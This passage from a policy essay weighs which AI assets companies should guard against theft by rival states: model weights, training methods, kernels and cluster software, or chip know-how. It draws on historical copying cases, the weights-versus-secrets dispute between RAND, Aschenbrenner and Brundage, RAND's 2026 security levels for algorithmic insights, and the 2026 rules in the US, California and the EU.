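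The Soviet Union had three B-29s and needed an industry to make more. A rival with stolen model weights could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed, and those copies could help with its engineering. No earlier stolen technology gave the thief that kind of help. Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity therefore applies to building the next model but not to using a stolen one.

It applies less to infrastructure software, because the files copy perfectly, but it still applies because they suit the original owner's machines. A Chinese developer with American software and Huawei's chips would be in roughly Tupolev's position, with a complete example to follow but different materials to build with. Unlike Tupolev, it could test a changed program within minutes.

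Chip manufacturing is the closest match to the older cases. As in Collins's laboratories, written instructions are not enough. CXMT fits that pattern, since it needed seven years after it allegedly obtained Samsung's recipe. An accelerator design is closer to the Soviet bomb, since a rival could have the complete design and still be unable to make the chip.

The East German results have mixed implications for AI. Chinese model developers are months behind American ones, so they have the skill to use a stolen kernel or training method quickly. Chinese chip factories are years behind, so by the same logic they would get less from stolen files. But a developer that is nearly level also has less to learn about running its chips efficiently, so a skilled follower could gain most from stolen training methods.

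Copying quickly matters more in AI than it did for mainframes or bombers. IBM took six years to replace the System/360, so a copy that arrived a few years late could still get plenty of use. Leading AI companies release new models within months of each other. A rival that took two years to reproduce a training system, as Tupolev did with the B-29, would end up with an obsolete one. Reproducing it in two weeks, which is sometimes realistic for software, could let the rival benefit before the secret lost its value.

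Copying seems to have reduced East German and Soviet engineers' own research, or at least tied it to somebody else's plans. This has not clearly happened in China's AI industry. DeepSeek has faced accusations of distillation, but it has also published original methods that American developers can use. Competition between Chinese companies probably helps, because a company that only copies would fall behind its domestic rivals as well as the Americans. East German state enterprises faced much less competition from one another.

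## What security rules protect, and the dispute over priorities

Security measures slow people down, so an AI company has to decide which assets to guard most closely. Most security rules for AI developers put model weights first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks training secrets need strong protection sooner than weights do. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, doubts that companies can keep many of those secrets.

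### The case for weights

RAND (2024) made the standard case for protecting weights after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and methods that went into a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights file may reveal, and enough chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

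Weights are also easier to guard than architectures or training data. Few researchers need the file, so a company can let them work through an interface that doesn't allow copying. An architecture is much smaller, more people have to know it, and an engineer can leave with it memorized. Developers often take their training data from public sources, so they don't fully control it.

The size of the weights file also helps protect it. If a company let only one megabyte a second leave the servers that hold a two-terabyte model, copying the whole file out would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A one-page description of a training method would get out in a few thousandths of a second. Anthropic added limits on outbound traffic in May 2025 to stop anyone from taking a full set of weights, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse,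 2025). In late 2023 the company's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights file.

RAND left source code, architecture and training data out of its study but called their confidentiality crucial to a developer's overall security. The study gives good reasons to think that companies can protect weights, though it doesn't test whether weights would speed up a rival more than those secrets would.

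### The case for secrets

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that training secrets needed top-level protection years before weights did. Stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not help China much, he wrote, and weights would become critical only when models could automate AI research. But companies were already developing the methods to build those models. A company can start guarding its next set of weights at any time before it trains them, but it can't take back a method that has already leaked.

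Aschenbrenner estimated that the algorithmic secrets would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China. Algorithms were getting about three times as efficient every year, so a tenfold gain would amount to two years of unpublished progress. By the formula for months saved, it would be worth about ten months to a rival whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and 25 months to one with a fixed stock of chips. He pointed out that the US was accepting large costs to keep Nvidia's chips out of China, perhaps tripling the cost of computing there, while its AI companies leaked secrets of similar value.

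The estimate assumes that the leading companies can get two years ahead and stay there. Aschenbrenner expected them to because they had stopped publishing their methods. He thought reinforcement learning and synthetic data would bring the next breakthroughs and that the US could still keep them from China. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a similar approach the following January, and Brundage has seen no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek developed it by distilling o1. Open models have since stayed months, not years, behind closed ones. Leaks could explain this, as Aschenbrenner would expect, but so could distillation and good engineering in China. If rivals can reproduce a breakthrough that quickly on their own, secrecy is worth less than he assumed.

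Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security slows research too much. He argued that a country is better off keeping 90% of its research speed and all of its discoveries than working at full speed and losing everything it finds. If security slows a company by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Against a foreign rival, that slowdown is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise have stolen and fully used more than a tenth of the year's discoveries. If the rival could use only half of what it stole, the threshold rises to a fifth.

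This calculation leaves out other American companies. A competitor that skipped the security would gain 1.2 months a year on a company that adopted it. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons because each company has a reason to skimp even if they would all be better off with strict security.

### Brundage on the price of secrecy

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage answers people who think protecting AI from state attackers is hopeless or too expensive. He agrees with them about most algorithmic secrets, which staff can remember, pass on in a sentence or two and take to their next employer. Dividing researchers into sealed-off groups leaves fewer people to spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. A company that slowed its research by half would fall behind, since none of the leaders was more than a few months ahead. Requiring security clearances would shut out the many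 non-citizens American AI companies depend on.

He thinks protecting weights is more realistic, and that governments and companies should share the cost of the technology for doing so. He adds that secrets are useful only to people with chips, and that most AI chips run models instead of training them. So he expects the most capable weights to matter even if the methods behind them leak. He would still protect some algorithmic secrets for a time.

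Aschenbrenner thinks companies can keep more secret than that. Thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, but perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He cites trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for a year or more, long enough for many secrets to go out of date, and California law largely denies AI companies that option. Dozens of people is also a lot when a team of five to ten might be able to retrain an older model.

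Recent evidence from companies supports Brundage on cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security in its research clusters brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Monitoring the models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI did this mainly to contain its own models after a security incident, so the figures don't measure what preventing theft would take. But isolating research computers from the internet serves both purposes and is a large part of what protection against states would require.

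Anthropic built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, including networks with no outside connection, and ran real work on it to measure how much productivity fell. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but in October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hasn't published the productivity figures, which would help to settle the dispute.

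### RAND's levels for algorithmic insights

RAND returned to the question in 2026 with a study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They held a workshop for it in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten others contributed to remotely. The experts rated how feasible each way of obtaining insights would be for attackers of different strength, and how well security measures would stop it. Where attackers were rated above the defenses, the team strengthened the proposed measures.

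The study lists 44 ways a company can lose insights, 38 of them taken from RAND's work on weights. Most of the six it adds concern people and what others can see or hear, such as former employees and casual conversations that somebody steers. Even amateurs can exploit some of the 44, such as badly configured systems, because these depend on the company's own carelessness.

The study sets out five levels of protection, each designed to stop a stronger attacker.

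| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with up to $1,000 and several days | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| 2 | One professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, or an insider | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; no personal devices for research |
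| 4 | 100 specialists with up to $10 million, a year and a state's support | Two people to open the most sensitive material; separate encryption for each compartment; travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion and several years | Isolated, shielded buildings; vetted staff; no remote work; living quarters on site |

These measures add to the ones RAND recommends for weights. A company could still choose different security levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights.

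The main tool is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that no single employee or computer holds all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who prepares training data and wants to know about another team's training recipe. At level 1 she can open the other team's files. At level 2 she sees only what that team has shared with her. At level 3 a colleague writes her a summary of how the recipe responds to different data, leaving out the recipe itself, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4 two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer passes her the summary on a storage device.

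At level 3 or above, a thief who broke into Dr. Chen's computer would get only the summary. But Dr. Chen would also lose the chance to notice something in the recipe that the other team had missed. How much this matters depends on which teams the company separates. In the small training runs by Patel and Han, gains from better data and better model design were mostly independent, so separating those teams might do little harm. Separating model designers from kernel engineers would probably do more, because new designs often need new kernels.

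The experts generally agreed on compartments and on the first two levels. They disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing, which people with an intelligence background mostly considered essential and some traditional cybersecurity specialists considered poor value. They also disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Only one participant was an expert in AI research, so the group was poorly placed to settle that question.

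Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't say which insights deserve protection. They leave companies to decide by weighing how dangerous an insight is, how soon somebody else will find it and the drawbacks of secrecy. A company can use the study to work out how to keep a secret from a given attacker.

### How far the definition reaches into infrastructure

RAND's examples of algorithmic insights include a good deal of infrastructure know-how, such as methods for splitting training across many chips, low-precision number formats, fast kernels for attention and software for serving many users at once. The study excludes weights, raw data and computing power from the category, along with public knowledge that a company hasn't built into something of its own.

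Orchestration is a borderline case. The study counts a custom training pipeline as an insight but gives no example of software for recovering from failures. Chip designs and factory processes seem to be excluded, because the study treats computing power as a separate input. But one passage covers all know-how that could meaningfully speed up AI progress, and a company could read that as including a better accelerator. Former Google engineer Linwei Ding took seven categories of secrets. On the narrower reading, the levels would probably apply to the three about software but not the four about hardware.

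### What the rules cover in 2026

AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly concern weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could substitute for scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It also recommends that developers show that theft of the weights wouldn't make a catastrophe much more likely. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Google's framework also uses a scale based on RAND's and focuses on stolen weights.

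These frameworks exist mainly to prevent catastrophes, not to limit how much time a theft would save a rival. A terrorist group could do far more harm with a dangerous model than with a fast kernel. A company could follow the frameworks fully and still lose the know-how that a competitor wants most.

Anthropic's practical measures go further than its policy. In October 2024 it planned to restrict access to training techniques and settings by role, and to monitor access to "high value IP" as well as weights. Its current roadmap sets a target of 1 July 2027 for major improvements to its defenses against attempts to compromise its weights or training. Anthropic also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so models that would be far more valuable to steal might arrive before those improvements are finished. The SL5 Task Force, a separate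 project, is working out what AI companies would need to reach RAND's highest security level.

Such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and its introductory text suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit both laws.

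The US export controls that began in October 2022 cover chips, many of the machines for making them, and the technology for developing and producing them. Ordinary training code and kernels mostly fall outside these controls, as does anything a company has already published. The controls also require Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. This requirement is unusual because it directly targets tacit knowledge, but it doesn't apply to the Korean engineers who moved to CXMT or to a Dutch engineer who leaves ASML.

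The US government came close to controlling weights as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, even GPT-5 would have fallen below that threshold. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

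Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum addressed know-how more directly. It defined "critical technical artifacts" as information, usually specific to one model or a related group, that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using powerful AI. Weights qualified, and in some cases so did the training methods and code behind them. A general-purpose kernel or scheduler probably wouldn't qualify, since it isn't specific to a model. The memorandum instructed government agencies and placed no duties on companies.

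The table shows which assets each set of rules protects.

| Rules | Legal force | Weights | Training methods | Kernels and cluster software | Chip technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Advice | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Advice | As a foundation | Yes | Partly | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | Not the focus | Not the focus | No |
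| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Unreleased ones | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes | Suggested | Suggested in part | No |
| US export controls | Binding | No, after the 2025 reversal | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes |
| US memorandum, October 2024 | Instructions to agencies | Yes | In some cases | Only if tied to a model | Not in this category |
| US trade-secret law | Binding, but acts after a theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

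Among these security rules, only trade-secret law clearly covers all four kinds of asset, but the Ding case showed that prosecutors may be able to prove only a small part of a large theft. Kernels and cluster software are the least protected of the four.

### Testing the priorities

How much protection an asset deserves depends on how much time a rival would gain by obtaining it, how well a company can protect it, how much protection hinders research, and how soon the asset will become public anyway. The times below come from the earlier estimates for a rival whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

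| Asset | Time a loss gives a rival | Can a company protect it? | Cost to research | Public anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole gap at once, then about two months of faster research | Best of the four | Low for staff who only use the model | Equally good open models in about four to six months |
| Training methods | Up to five months for a year's progress | Poorly when the idea is small | High if teams can't talk freely | Weeks to years |
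| Kernels and cluster software | About one to three months | Moderately, since many engineers need the code | Moderate | Often within months |
| Chip designs and factory know-how | One to seven months, after a year or more of work | Moderately, since staff and suppliers move between companies | Probably low, because chip companies already restrict access | Designs partly within a few years, factory know-how rarely |

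Weights do well on three of the four questions, but open models catch up with them quickly. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and by July Meta was giving away its successor, so guarding the original any longer would have made little sense. The abandoned export rule would likewise have stopped covering a closed model once a better open one appeared. If models come to do most AI research, though, weights will be worth more, and Aschenbrenner wanted the strictest weight security for that situation.

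Training methods can give a rival more lasting help than model weights, but only if they stay secret for long enough. The methods most worth guarding are those that outsiders can't infer from a finished model and that few other companies could afford to discover. Results from very large training runs and records of failed experiments fit that description, and they are also bulky. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that large, complex insights are harder to steal than small ones, so a company's experiment logs and training code have some of the natural protection that weights have. A company could protect them more strongly than ordinary documents without trying to stop every conversation between researchers.

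The weakness of that middle course is that engineers need the code all day, and so do the AI agents that now write much of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another. Their level 4 bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own computers, although a frontier developer can run its own assistants.

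Kernels and cluster software deserve strong protection mainly against rivals with the same hardware. For most of this software, the first two security levels would be enough, since they cost little and would stop careless leaks that even amateurs can exploit. Level 4 would make it harder for engineers to fix a stalled cluster quickly, and each hour of delay on a 100,000-chip cluster wastes 100,000 chip-hours.

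Know-how saves more time for a rival that can't add chips, so the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad gives some Chinese developers more reason to seek American training methods. If the US wants its chip controls to have their full effect, it has to give those methods higher priority than its export rules do now.

### The benefits of openness

Some researchers think such rules protect too much. In a Stanford policy brief cited by VentureBeat, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and colleagues argue that open models reduce market concentration, encourage innovation and make AI more transparent. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that security usually comes from openness, because anyone can inspect the work. William Falcon of Lightning AI said it was already too late to stop the spread, since people know how to train models.

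The case for openness is stronger for infrastructure than for weights. Heather Frase of CSET pointed out that the people most at risk from ordinary open-source software were usually those who installed it, whereas open weights can hurt people who never chose to use them, such as victims of deepfake scams. A published kernel or scheduler is much closer to ordinary software, since it can speed up a dangerous project but can't write a scam or design a weapon.

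Companies that publish infrastructure know-how can benefit too, as Google hoped to when it released Kubernetes. When Meta and ByteDance describe the faults that stopped their clusters, other operators can look for the same faults and publish their own findings.

Much of that benefit goes to companies that sell something alongside the software, such as chips or cloud services. A company that earns its money from models gains less by giving away its kernels. A published method also helps Chinese developers as much as it helps American universities. Publishing after a delay, as Google usually does with its TPUs, avoids some of these drawbacks.

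Sharing makes the most sense for know-how that makes theft harder. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for open, well-documented software that lets employees use and adjust a model but not copy its weights. Every developer needs something like it, and smaller ones can't afford to build it alone. A stolen model is dangerous whichever company it came from, so the leading developers would benefit if their competitors used the software too.
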